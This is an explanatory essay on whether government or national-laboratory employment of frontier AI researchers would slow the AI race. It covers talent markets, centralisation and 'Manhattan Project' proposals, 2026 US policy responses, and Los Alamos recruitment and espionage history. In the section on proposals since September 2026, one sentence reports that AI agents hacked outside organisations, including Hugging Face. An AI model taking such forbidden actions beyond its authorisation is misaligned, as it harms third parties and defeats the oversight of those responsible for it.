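# Government and National-Laboratory Employment of Frontier AI Researchers: Would It Slow the Race?

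## Why might public employment of AI researchers slow a race?

Frontier AI researchers help build or study the most capable AI systems. Most work for a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which compete to build the best system first and constantly hire from one another. Several proposals would have governments employ some of these researchers instead, in a national laboratory, an effort like the Manhattan Project, or a laboratory shared by several countries. Some supporters hope this would slow the race or make it less intense without stopping it.

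A national laboratory is a publicly funded research site. In the United States, the government usually owns the site, while a contractor runs it and employs the staff. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage argues for a "CERN for AI". He explains that CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is where a group of countries built and jointly manage expensive scientific instruments. A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. If a public AI project did classified work, even a brilliant researcher couldn't take part in it without a clearance.

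### Who the researchers are, and why companies bid for them

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can build frontier AI systems at scale. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, put the number at perhaps a few hundred, without giving a source. Estimates that Reuters gathered for a 2025 story, carried by Gulf Times, ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand. This range matters to the argument because a public laboratory that hired fifty people would take a twentieth of a pool of a thousand, but more or less everyone in a pool of a few dozen.

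On any of these counts the group is small next to the companies themselves. OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees in 2025, with stock awards averaging $1.5 million each, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Most of the hiring isn't for research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reviewed the companies' careers pages in early March and found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, well behind sales. Vacancies are only a rough guide to current staff, but a government that wanted to affect the race through researchers would probably need to employ only a small, expensive part of the industry's workforce.

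The companies bid so hard because they think a few individuals can determine whether a model succeeds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote admiringly of researchers who are 10,000 times as effective as the average, though that number doesn't appear to be a measurement. The evidence that methods matter is stronger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, states that better algorithms halved the compute language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. (Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train, test and run AI models.) At that rate, a company whose methods were a year out of date would need about three times the compute to get the same result, so a company that spends billions on chips has good reason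 to pay a lot for somebody who can close the gap. The RAND figure doesn't show how much of the gain any one researcher produces.

### What moves when a researcher moves

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a week (Southern, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in a year, reportedly to return to OpenAI (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

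These researchers take know-how with them, meaning whatever a developer needs to build frontier AI beyond chips and published papers. Some of it is secrets that could be written on a page. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and moves mainly when people move. *Hivemind* (2026), in a discussion of knowledge at work, quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line about it, "we can know more than we can tell". Typical examples are a team's reasons for building something the way it did, the failures it remembers, and its unwritten rules of thumb. People learn such things by working beside somebody more experienced, so the expert's time becomes the bottleneck, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out. A rival that wants this tacit knowledge more or less has to hire someone who has it.

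A confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from handing over a particular secret, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that neither such agreements nor trade-secret law stops tacit expertise and general methods from spreading as people change jobs.

The effect of the moves on the companies is less certain. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. By 2022 the top tenth of recruiting firms took in 73% of the AI workers who moved, up from 56% in 2010. Firms that became more central in this network of moves were worth slightly more the following year (about 2.3% for each standard deviation of centrality), after controlling for the number of AI workers each firm had. This could be because new hires bring something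 valuable with them, or because promising firms attract both good staff and investors. The data also cover a far broader group of AI workers than the few hundred people at the frontier.

The companies may also have few secrets worth taking to a rival. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier company is about as informative as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead, partly because openly released models aren't very far behind closed ones. But they were asking what helps somebody to make AI go well, not what helps a rival to build a model. They also considered only information, and a person who knows how to get a huge training run to work brings skill as well. Still, if the secrets go stale in a few months, keeping them from a rival delays it by only a few months.

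### Taking people out of the bidding

Public employment could slow the race most directly by keeping researchers out of companies. While a researcher works at a public laboratory, she isn't training any company's next model.

Public employment slows a race only if companies can't easily replace the researchers who leave. Replacing them with new hires, promoted staff or AI systems is called backfilling, and there are signs that the companies are fairly good at it. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI, told Reuters that his team had gained mathematicians who would never have entered the field if progress had been slower, and a firm that tracks AI talent found that Anthropic was hiring people with backgrounds in theoretical physics. When Mira Murati left OpenAI to found Thinking Machines Lab, she recruited 20 OpenAI employees before announcing the company, but OpenAI was still among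 the leaders a year later. High pay suggests that companies regard the next-best candidate as worse, but it doesn't show how much slower they would go with that candidate. AI systems may also come to do more of the work, and Axios reports that some researchers already worry this would weaken their bargaining position.

The effect also depends on where the recruits come from. Hiring mostly from the leading company would let its competitors catch up, which could intensify the race, while hiring mostly from those competitors would leave the leader to carry on as before. Public employment might also help the remaining teams work faster by calming the job market, since constant departures currently interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

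### Keeping know-how away from rivals

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI for a public laboratory when she would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't get what she knows, but OpenAI still has its code, its documents and her former colleagues. Her move therefore mainly slows diffusion, the spread of know-how to other companies, other countries or the public, and it may barely slow the leading company.

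Private employers already do something similar. Google DeepMind has reportedly used agreements to bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while paying them not to work (Fortune, 2025). If algorithms keep improving at the pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, they become about 1.7 times as efficient in six months and 2.8 times in twelve, so a good part of what a researcher remembers would be outdated by the time she starts her new job. Several years in a public post could make her knowledge even more outdated.

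But the comparison holds only if her knowledge goes stale, and at a public laboratory that worked on frontier systems it wouldn't. She would keep learning new methods, and she would take them with her when she left for a company. So either she has to stay, or the laboratory has to do work that is of limited use to the companies.

The laboratory would also have to keep its own discoveries from leaking, which is difficult because the valuable ideas sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of them are compact enough to leak through a chat or a glimpse of a screen. As the main defence, the RAND team recommends compartmentalisation, which limits each worker to the secrets their task requires. Brundage has a similar arrangement in mind when he describes his joint project as a "sponge" that would soak up insights from around the world and let only some of them back out.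 Compartments might also reduce what departing employees can take with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which follows AI workers between US firms from 2010 to 2023, finds that "flat and lean" employers produce generalists who bring more knowledge to their next job. A compartmentalised laboratory is nearly the opposite of such an employer, but the data come from firms, so it is a guess whether the pattern would hold for government laboratories.

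### An employer with less reason to hurry

A company that holds a model back risks losing customers and staff to whoever releases first. A public laboratory doesn't have to sell anything, so in principle it can wait until it understands what it has built.

A government laboratory's willingness to go slowly does little to slow the race unless the laboratory is also ahead. If several companies are close behind or already in front, they set the pace, and a cautious laboratory slows only its own work. Brundage's plan gains time by consolidating development in one project with a long lead, and he accepts that the strength of outside developers would limit how long that project could pause. Recruiting some researchers doesn't produce such a lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a successful national project would have to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones.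 *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government could largely achieve centralisation, meaning a single government-led project that replaces the competing developers, by monopolising compute. It also warns that a careless version could damage national security more than keeping the status quo.

Governments can have their own reasons to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. A public employer that held this view might well push its researchers harder than a company would, even without pressure from shareholders.

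### How a public laboratory could speed things up

A new laboratory might just add another competitor to the race. It would bid for the same people and, if it built frontier systems, for the same chips.

Brundage expects his joint project to accelerate AI capabilities once it has dealt with security and safety. The members would pool their compute and ideas, and would move some of the compute from safety research to building more capable models. He observes that companies seem to surprise one another with new results fairly often, which suggests that each knows things the others don't. That observation supports both sides of the argument. If researchers stay apart, each company has to rediscover what its rivals already know, which slows everyone down. If they work together, they can share that knowledge and progress faster.

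A public laboratory could also train researchers who later join companies. If people learn tacit knowledge by working beside experts, a laboratory full of experts will produce more of them, and some of its junior staff will leave for the companies after a few years. Staff on secondment, who work at the laboratory for a while but remain employed by a company, are expected to return to that company. Very strict secrecy would reduce this flow of expertise, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that closing off every route for espionage could deprive a country of the multinational talent its leading companies rely on. Some of those people might then work for a competitor abroad.

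### Slower progress, slower spread and lower pay

Slower progress at the frontier, slower diffusion and a cheaper labour market are separate effects, and each can occur without the others. DeepMind's reported agreements delay the spread of know-how without slowing DeepMind itself. A public laboratory that published everything might draw researchers away from the frontier and still help companies further back catch up.

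Falling pay is the least reliable of these signs that a public laboratory is slowing the race. A government that bid seriously for researchers would raise their pay, at least at first, even if its hiring slowed the companies down. And if AI systems take over much of the research, pay could fall while progress speeds up.

### What the case depends on

A government might be able to recruit researchers without matching the highest bid, but it would need to offer something besides a salary. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer was not the best one he had financially, and that he took it because the company would commit people and compute to the work he wanted to do.

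A laboratory project that required security clearances could have trouble clearing many of the researchers it wanted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that, as of 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate studies in China.

Would the researchers' know-how stay with a public employer, given that the world's richest companies struggle to retain the same people? If it did, would the race slow, or would the companies hire replacements and continue?

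## What has been proposed, and which proposals aim to slow the race?

Whether a researcher's know-how stays where it is depends partly on which public employer she joins, and whether she changes employer at all. Several of the proposals are named after the Manhattan Project, the wartime US effort to build the atomic bomb, but have little else in common. A few would leave every researcher in her current job.

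### Five forms of public project

| Form | Who employs the researcher | Who controls the results | Does private frontier work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service post | A government department or agency | The same department or agency | Yes |
| Contractor-run national laboratory | The contractor | The government, through its contract | Yes, unless a separate law stops it |
| Centralised project | The government, a contractor or her existing company | The government | Only inside the project |
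| Intergovernmental laboratory | The laboratory, or a home institution that lends her | The member governments jointly | Depends on the plan |
| Short tour or reserve | Her usual employer, or the government for a fixed term | The agency she helps | Yes |

The US Navy owns and runs the Naval Research Laboratory, so scientists there work directly for the government. A contractor runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is the more usual arrangement. Brundage's joint project and various European plans would create intergovernmental laboratories. Specialists in a reserve would keep their ordinary jobs and be called on in an emergency.

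Only a centralised project removes competing developers by design, so companies can't undo its effect by replacing the researchers they lose. But it slows progress only if the government running it wants to go slowly, and most of the governments in these proposals don't.

### Plans to get there first

The best-known US proposal is openly intended to speed up the race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all mental work (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so most researchers could have stayed with their employers.

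Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a "Manhattan Project" for AGI would share the original's huge funding and urgency but wouldn't need to gather the scientists at a remote site. It could even consist of secret support for companies in many places. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of US economic output, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. By comparison, CERN's Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build.

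Money on that scale doesn't always help. Levin and Maas point out that a government that started in 1932 couldn't have built an atomic bomb by 1935 on any budget, because physicists hadn't yet broken the problem into pieces that engineers could work on. Once researchers have done that, many teams can work in parallel, and more funding generally brings faster progress. A well-funded public project would therefore speed up AGI if research has reached that stage, and would mostly waste money if it hasn't.

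*"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, a prediction-market question, quotes a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the core research team of "a few hundred researchers" will move to a secure location, with a government project under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. By some estimates, that would be nearly all frontier researchers. The move would end the bidding for staff, at least in the United States, but the researchers would be working on the same goal with government backing.

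*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) looks in more detail at how such a project could work. Harris and Harris, from the company Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including special-forces operators, intelligence professionals and people at the leading AI companies. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier company. If so, an advance at one of these companies may help China before it helps the US government, and the United States has no real lead until it secures these companies.

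They propose a new data centre with security designed in from the beginning, plus operations to disrupt similar projects in rival countries. They write that it isn't obvious whether the government should nationalise the companies or contract with them. They want to slow China by stopping theft and interfering with Chinese projects. For the American side, they call speed an imperative and warn that construction might have to start within months. Tight security would probably slow American research a little as well, which they would consider a drawback.

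The White House also compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched the programme in November 2025 to connect AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The programme aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. It isn't meant to train a bigger chatbot, and any slowing of frontier development would be unintended.

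### Plans to restrain the race

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond proposed that the US government compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under civilian officials. The leaders would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules, which he hoped would "forestall the present arms-race dynamic".

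Hammond sorted the companies' work by risk. They could extend existing models and sell products as before. To build a model one step beyond GPT-4, the leading model at the time, they would have to disclose the plan, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. They could carry out the largest training runs only under official oversight, in secure, government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. They would also work together on the most powerful models.

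Under this proposal, the government would restrain companies by controlling where they may train models, but their researchers would still work for them. Hammond comes closest to proposing public employment when he suggests that some of the new data centres serve as "a jobs program" for interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

It's also unclear that his project would slow the race overall. He wanted the government to spend billions on models far more powerful than companies could then justify building, so that researchers could see dangerous abilities years before such models became commercial. He points out that the wartime project tried to master the bomb, not delay it. The companies' own staff would do much of this work, and it's hard to see how they would keep what they learned out of their other projects.

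Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, made a stricter proposal in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times. Experts would do all AGI work on an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw every other attempt to build AGI, and a system could leave the island for commercial use only after its builders had proved it safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for research run by an intergovernmental body without a profit motive.

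Of all these plans, the island gives a public laboratory the clearest role in slowing the race, but most of the slowdown would come from the ban. The ban would stop researchers from building at companies whether or not the island offered them jobs, and without it any who preferred to stay at a company could carry on. The island would matter mainly as a place for the work to continue under supervision, and perhaps as a way to make the ban acceptable to the people it affected. The ban would also have to hold in other countries, or the work could move there.

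Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a government that had already taken control of AGI development could remain able to stop it. She takes no position on whether to centralise. Her main proposal is that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying capabilities.

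These brakes could work, but they would conflict with the project's likely purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a US government would start such a project to reach AGI before its adversaries, so a board that ordered a long pause would be telling the government to accept the risk of coming second. She therefore recommends that the project also track adversaries' progress and develop ways to verify an international agreement on limiting AI.

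The government could use the Defense Production Act to establish the monopoly on compute that she suggests as a route to centralisation, without taking over any company. Under the Act, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

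*AI 2040*, a recent scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and other researchers at the AI Futures Project, describes a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan relies partly on spreading know-how, so concentrating researchers in a secret laboratory would undermine it.

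### How likely is a government-led project?

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, report that participants in a forecasting exercise gave a government-led project about a one-in-three chance of building the first system of the kind being forecast. The exercise has wrongly gained a reputation for showing that a new Manhattan Project is impossible. The economist Sebastien Laye, for example, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that it "confirmed" such a project wasn't feasible.

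The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the exercise as a three-hour online workshop. RAND supplied the facilitator and the forecasting software, and the acknowledgements don't mention a funder. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part. They made their own forecasts, then saw one another's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms. The organisers also showed them data on 35 past American innovations. After a discussion, they gave their final forecasts.

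The question was whether a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms, assuming that the first such system is built in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Regulation didn't count, nor did buying a model that a company had already built.

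The average forecast was 34%, with 28% from the forecasters and 40% from the policy experts. The participants split it among five ways of running the project:

| How the government runs the project | Average forecast | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Two or more laboratories, public or private |
| Single private contractor | 9% | The company |
| Government laboratory | 4% | A single government laboratory |
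| Nationalisation | 4% | A company at first, then a government laboratory |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The company |

The participants' estimates add up to about an 8% chance that a single government laboratory would finish development, against 12% for a company working under contract or compulsion. Even the 8% overstates the chance that researchers would become public employees, because it includes laboratories that the government owns but a contractor runs, as at Livermore, and nationalisations in which the government takes over only the weights of the half-built model and not the staff.

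The participants' reasons had a lot to do with talent. Four thought government laboratories were too far behind the companies, in compute and especially in people, to catch up in time. Others worried that employees would resign if the government nationalised their company, or would leave for a competitor, possibly a foreign one, if the government compelled the company to work for it. One participant did think a government laboratory could succeed if the government first banned AGI research at companies and then hired the people who had lost their jobs. This is close to Hogarth's island proposal, in which a ban also comes first.

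These numbers are uncertain. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and the discussion barely changed anybody's mind. The historical comparison depends heavily on which cases seem relevant, since the government had led 78% of the past megaprojects in the data but only 23% of the past AI developments. The question was also about who would finish first, so the numbers don't include the chance that a government launches a project but loses. In October 2025, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for Anthony's question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was November 2027.

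Laye wanted a partnership like Operation Warp Speed, through which the US government hurried COVID-19 vaccines to market. Officials would set targets, coordinate compute and fund ambitious research in public laboratories and start-ups. He was not seeking a slower alternative, and was certain that the partnership would produce the tenfold research accelerator within a year.

### Proposals since September 2026

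One workshop participant thought a sudden disaster might push the government to nationalise a company. Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies later signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The White House responded with a new task force and a voluntary accord under which developers agreed to host outside evaluators. It didn't take over any company, though it might after a worse incident.

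On 4 October, President Trump named four officials to lead the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is now his administration's term for AI in general.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other three head the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel office. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had no statutory authority and no budget, so it couldn't run a laboratory even if its members wanted one.

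The Super Intelligence Force can make recommendations and has 120 days to do so. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its charter reportedly also asks whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about hacking and security breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the charter and mentions no plan to centralise development or hire researchers away from companies, but the White House hasn't released much detail. A hiring scheme is still possible, since the government's personnel chief is a vice-chair.

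In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton says that developers must answer for what their systems do, and that the government should stay informed at each step while "not holding people back". He doesn't sound like he is planning a slowdown. RAND advises the government to keep its options open and prepare "break-glass plans" for a crisis, according to a summary by Jack Clark of Anthropic in *Import AI 473* (2026). A centralised project might be one of those plans, but Clark doesn't mention such a project in his summary.

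In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on the boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The bill comes closer to nationalisation than any White House proposal, but researchers would still work for the same companies.

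Public directors could press a company to slow down, but the government would also have a financial interest in its growth. Senator Angus King objected in Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026) that a stake would give the government a built-in conflict of interest when it considered regulation. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the fund would also pay every American more than $1,000 in dividends, and voters might object if the government put those payments at risk.

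On 1 October Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework that would leave AI companies private but require them to apply for a federal charter. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress, and developers would have to show in isolated government testing facilities that high-risk systems were safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan would create some public jobs for researchers, because those facilities would need people who understand frontier systems, but any slowdown would come mainly from the approval process.

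The most direct attempt to stop the race is a pair of bills from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bills would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations until a federal review process is running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. They would also ban superintelligence. The legislation would apply to researchers in their current jobs, so the pause would not depend on public laboratories recruiting anyone.

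Both bills were still in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. The new majority hasn't agreed on an approach to AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House AI panel to protect their own committees' authority over AI.

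## How did the Manhattan Project recruit and hold its scientists?

Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico site where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, is the part of the Manhattan Project that most resembles an AI laboratory. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos. They planned for about a hundred scientists when it opened in the spring of 1943, but its working population then doubled about every nine months.

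The Manhattan Project brought scientists together at Los Alamos to save time. In 1942 universities across the country were running separate experiments for the bomb, and the physicist John Manley travelled between them trying to coordinate the work. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, quotes Manley's recollection that it was "just impossible to try to run a railroad that way", partly because nobody could discuss the results by telephone. Los Alamos is therefore a useful precedent for how a government can recruit and keep researchers, but a poor one for using government employment to slow research.

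### Recruiting people who already had jobs

By the time Los Alamos opened, most good physicists were already doing war research, such as work on radar. Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 travelling around the country to recruit them, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. The core of his staff came from university groups that had already been working on the bomb under him. They brought their equipment, including two particle accelerators from Wisconsin, and Harvard lent a third. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, says this equipment let work start much earlier than it otherwise could have.

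One group at Princeton was easy to recruit because it had just lost its project. Robert Wilson's team had been developing a way to separate uranium until early 1943, when Ernest Lawrence of the University of California cancelled the work in favour of his own method. Wilson later called his group "a research team without a problem", and they signed up for Los Alamos together. One participant in the AI forecasting workshop imagined much the same sequence, with a government banning AGI research at companies and then hiring the staff.

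Other recruits needed their employers to release them. James Conant, who headed the government's National Defense Research Committee, helped get people out of other war projects. Donald Kerst had built an X-ray machine that the laboratory badly wanted, but the University of Illinois didn't release him until August 1943.

Civilian scientists had much less freedom to change jobs than AI researchers have today, although Groves complained that they had "complete freedom in their choice of jobs". Federal rules restricted moves between essential jobs, wage controls limited what another employer could offer, and a young man who left war work risked losing his protection from the draft.

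The laboratory had more trouble hiring technicians and administrators than senior scientists. *Los Alamos*, another history of the site, explains that recruiters could tell only scientists about the work, so everyone else had to accept a job without knowing where it was or what it was for. Hawkins and his co-authors think the scientists' interest in the problem, and their belief that it mattered, largely made up for the isolation. Many of the scientists had also taken only temporary leave from their universities, so joining didn't mean giving up a career.

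Many of the senior scientists came from abroad. Three of the nine physicists at the summer 1942 conference in Berkeley that reviewed the theory of the bomb were immigrants: Hans Bethe from Germany, Edward Teller from Hungary and Felix Bloch from Switzerland. Bethe later led the laboratory's theoretical division, while Enrico Fermi, from Italy, and George Kistiakowsky, from what is now Ukraine, led two other divisions. A British Mission of 19 scientists also joined the laboratory, including several refugees from continental Europe.

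Formal clearance was slow, especially in the first months. In September 1943 the laboratory adopted a system in which staff could vouch for one another's loyalty where the usual checks weren't enough.

### Why a university became the employer

Groves first wanted the scientists to be commissioned officers in a military laboratory. Oppenheimer did not much mind wearing a uniform, but many of the people he wanted refused. According to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, he warned that if the physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stayed away, others who had already agreed to come would reconsider. Robert Bacher, one of those physicists, joined on the understanding that he would resign as soon as the laboratory became military.

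Under the compromise, the University of California employed the civilian staff through a government contract, and the Army ran the surrounding post. Groves kept the option of putting the scientists in uniform from 1944, but never used it.

The university knew little about what it had agreed to run. Robert Underhill, who negotiated for it, heard that the project would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year, and nobody told him what it was for. The university's officers handled pay and purchasing, mostly from Los Angeles, but had almost no say in policy, and Groves still controlled the project. Seidel thinks having a university as the employer nevertheless helped recruitment, because scientists were more comfortable with a university than with the Army or a company.

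### A pay rule that nobody liked

The laboratory paid some scientists, mainly younger ones, on a government scale based on their degrees and the years since they had earned them. It paid the others under a "no loss no gain" rule, which kept their pay at its previous rate. Universities normally paid for a ten-month year, so recruits from universities received twelve-tenths of their old salary for working all twelve months.

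The rule preserved the gap between university and industrial pay at the laboratory. For example, a professor who had earned $4,000 for ten months would get $4,800 a year at Los Alamos, while an industrial physicist who had earned $6,000 for a full year would still get $6,000, even if they did the same job. The laboratory also had to pay technicians the going rate for their trade, so a skilled technician without a degree often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above him.

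The laboratory struggled to correct these inequities. Its personnel director drafted a policy on pay and promotion in June 1943, but the Army didn't approve it until February 1944, and the laboratory couldn't promote anyone in the meantime. Even then, the policy virtually froze salaries above $400 a month. David Hawkins and colleagues call pay the personnel office's greatest single difficulty. Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, worked in the laboratory's administration and may have been inclined to blame the Army's contracting officer, but the delays are well documented.

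This friction doesn't seem to have driven many senior scientists away during the war. They hadn't come for the money, and few could have earned much more elsewhere. The same pay rule would cost a government far more if it hired AI researchers, because it would have to match what the companies pay them.

### The draft

The scientific and technical staff were under thirty on average, so most of the men were liable for military service. The laboratory could ask the draft authorities to defer them but couldn't explain what they did or why it mattered. It relied on cooperative officials in New Mexico and, increasingly, on the Manhattan Project's certification that it needed the men.

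In February 1944 the War Department stopped allowing deferments for men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. Los Alamos had a small group of highly trained men of that age, whom the Army drafted and sent straight back as members of its Special Engineer Detachment, a unit for soldiers with technical skills. The detachment also supplied new graduates and machinists whom the laboratory couldn't find as civilians. By August 1945 about 1,800 of its soldiers worked at the site.

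These soldiers couldn't resign or seek a competing offer. They often worked long hours in the laboratory and still had barracks duties, and Army promotion was their only material reward for good technical work. Married soldiers couldn't bring their wives to Los Alamos or nearby towns. The draft was effective at keeping them, but it left many unwilling to stay once they had a choice.

### Open discussion behind a fence

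Groves normally protected secrets by compartmentalisation. Many of the scientists had worked under such rules in other war research and thought them harmful. They argued that physicists, chemists and engineers needed to talk to one another to solve problems that nobody had yet identified.

Oppenheimer won an exception for discussion inside the laboratory, and in return the scientists accepted tighter restrictions on contact with outsiders. Until the autumn of 1944 they couldn't travel beyond the local area or meet outside friends except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943 censors read their mail. Scientists couldn't keep accounts at the bank in Santa Fe, because that would have given the bank a list of who worked at the laboratory.

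A weekly colloquium gave scientific staff a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Groves objected that people were discussing too much of the overall project there, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They settled on admitting scientists but excluding technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Speakers also sometimes left out figures that would have been useful to an enemy.

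Compartmentalisation remained in force between Los Alamos and the project's other sites and caused problems. The laboratory learned about uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, more or less by accident. It also needed to know when the factories would deliver enough uranium and plutonium, but the estimates it received in the summer of 1943 were vague and contradictory. Its governing board warned that the laboratory couldn't plan properly and that delays would follow. Oppenheimer didn't get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November.

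The isolation of Los Alamos would be hard to copy at an AI company, where people go home each evening and have friends at rival firms. A public laboratory could impose similar isolation, but would have to persuade researchers to accept a way of life that many physicists found hard even during a world war.

### What leaked anyway

At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British Mission, gave detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate and the youngest scientist at the site, supplied data on implosion, the method of setting off a nuclear explosion by squeezing plutonium with explosives. The Department of Energy considers his information an important supplement to what Fuchs provided. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, sketched parts used to shape the explosives.

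Their information reached Moscow through couriers. In June 1945 Harry Gold, an American chemist, met Fuchs in Santa Fe and Greenglass in Albuquerque, then took their material to a Soviet intelligence officer in New York. Hall used other couriers, including a friend from Harvard. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The estimate is necessarily rough, since nobody knows how quickly Soviet scientists would have settled on a design without help. They still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took much of the time between 1945 and 1949.

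Oppenheimer's open discussions don't fully explain the leaks. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked on implosion or on parts for it, and Greenglass wasn't eligible to attend the colloquium. Tighter compartments inside the laboratory would probably have limited what Fuchs and Hall could pass on, but wouldn't have stopped them from revealing what they learned in their own jobs.

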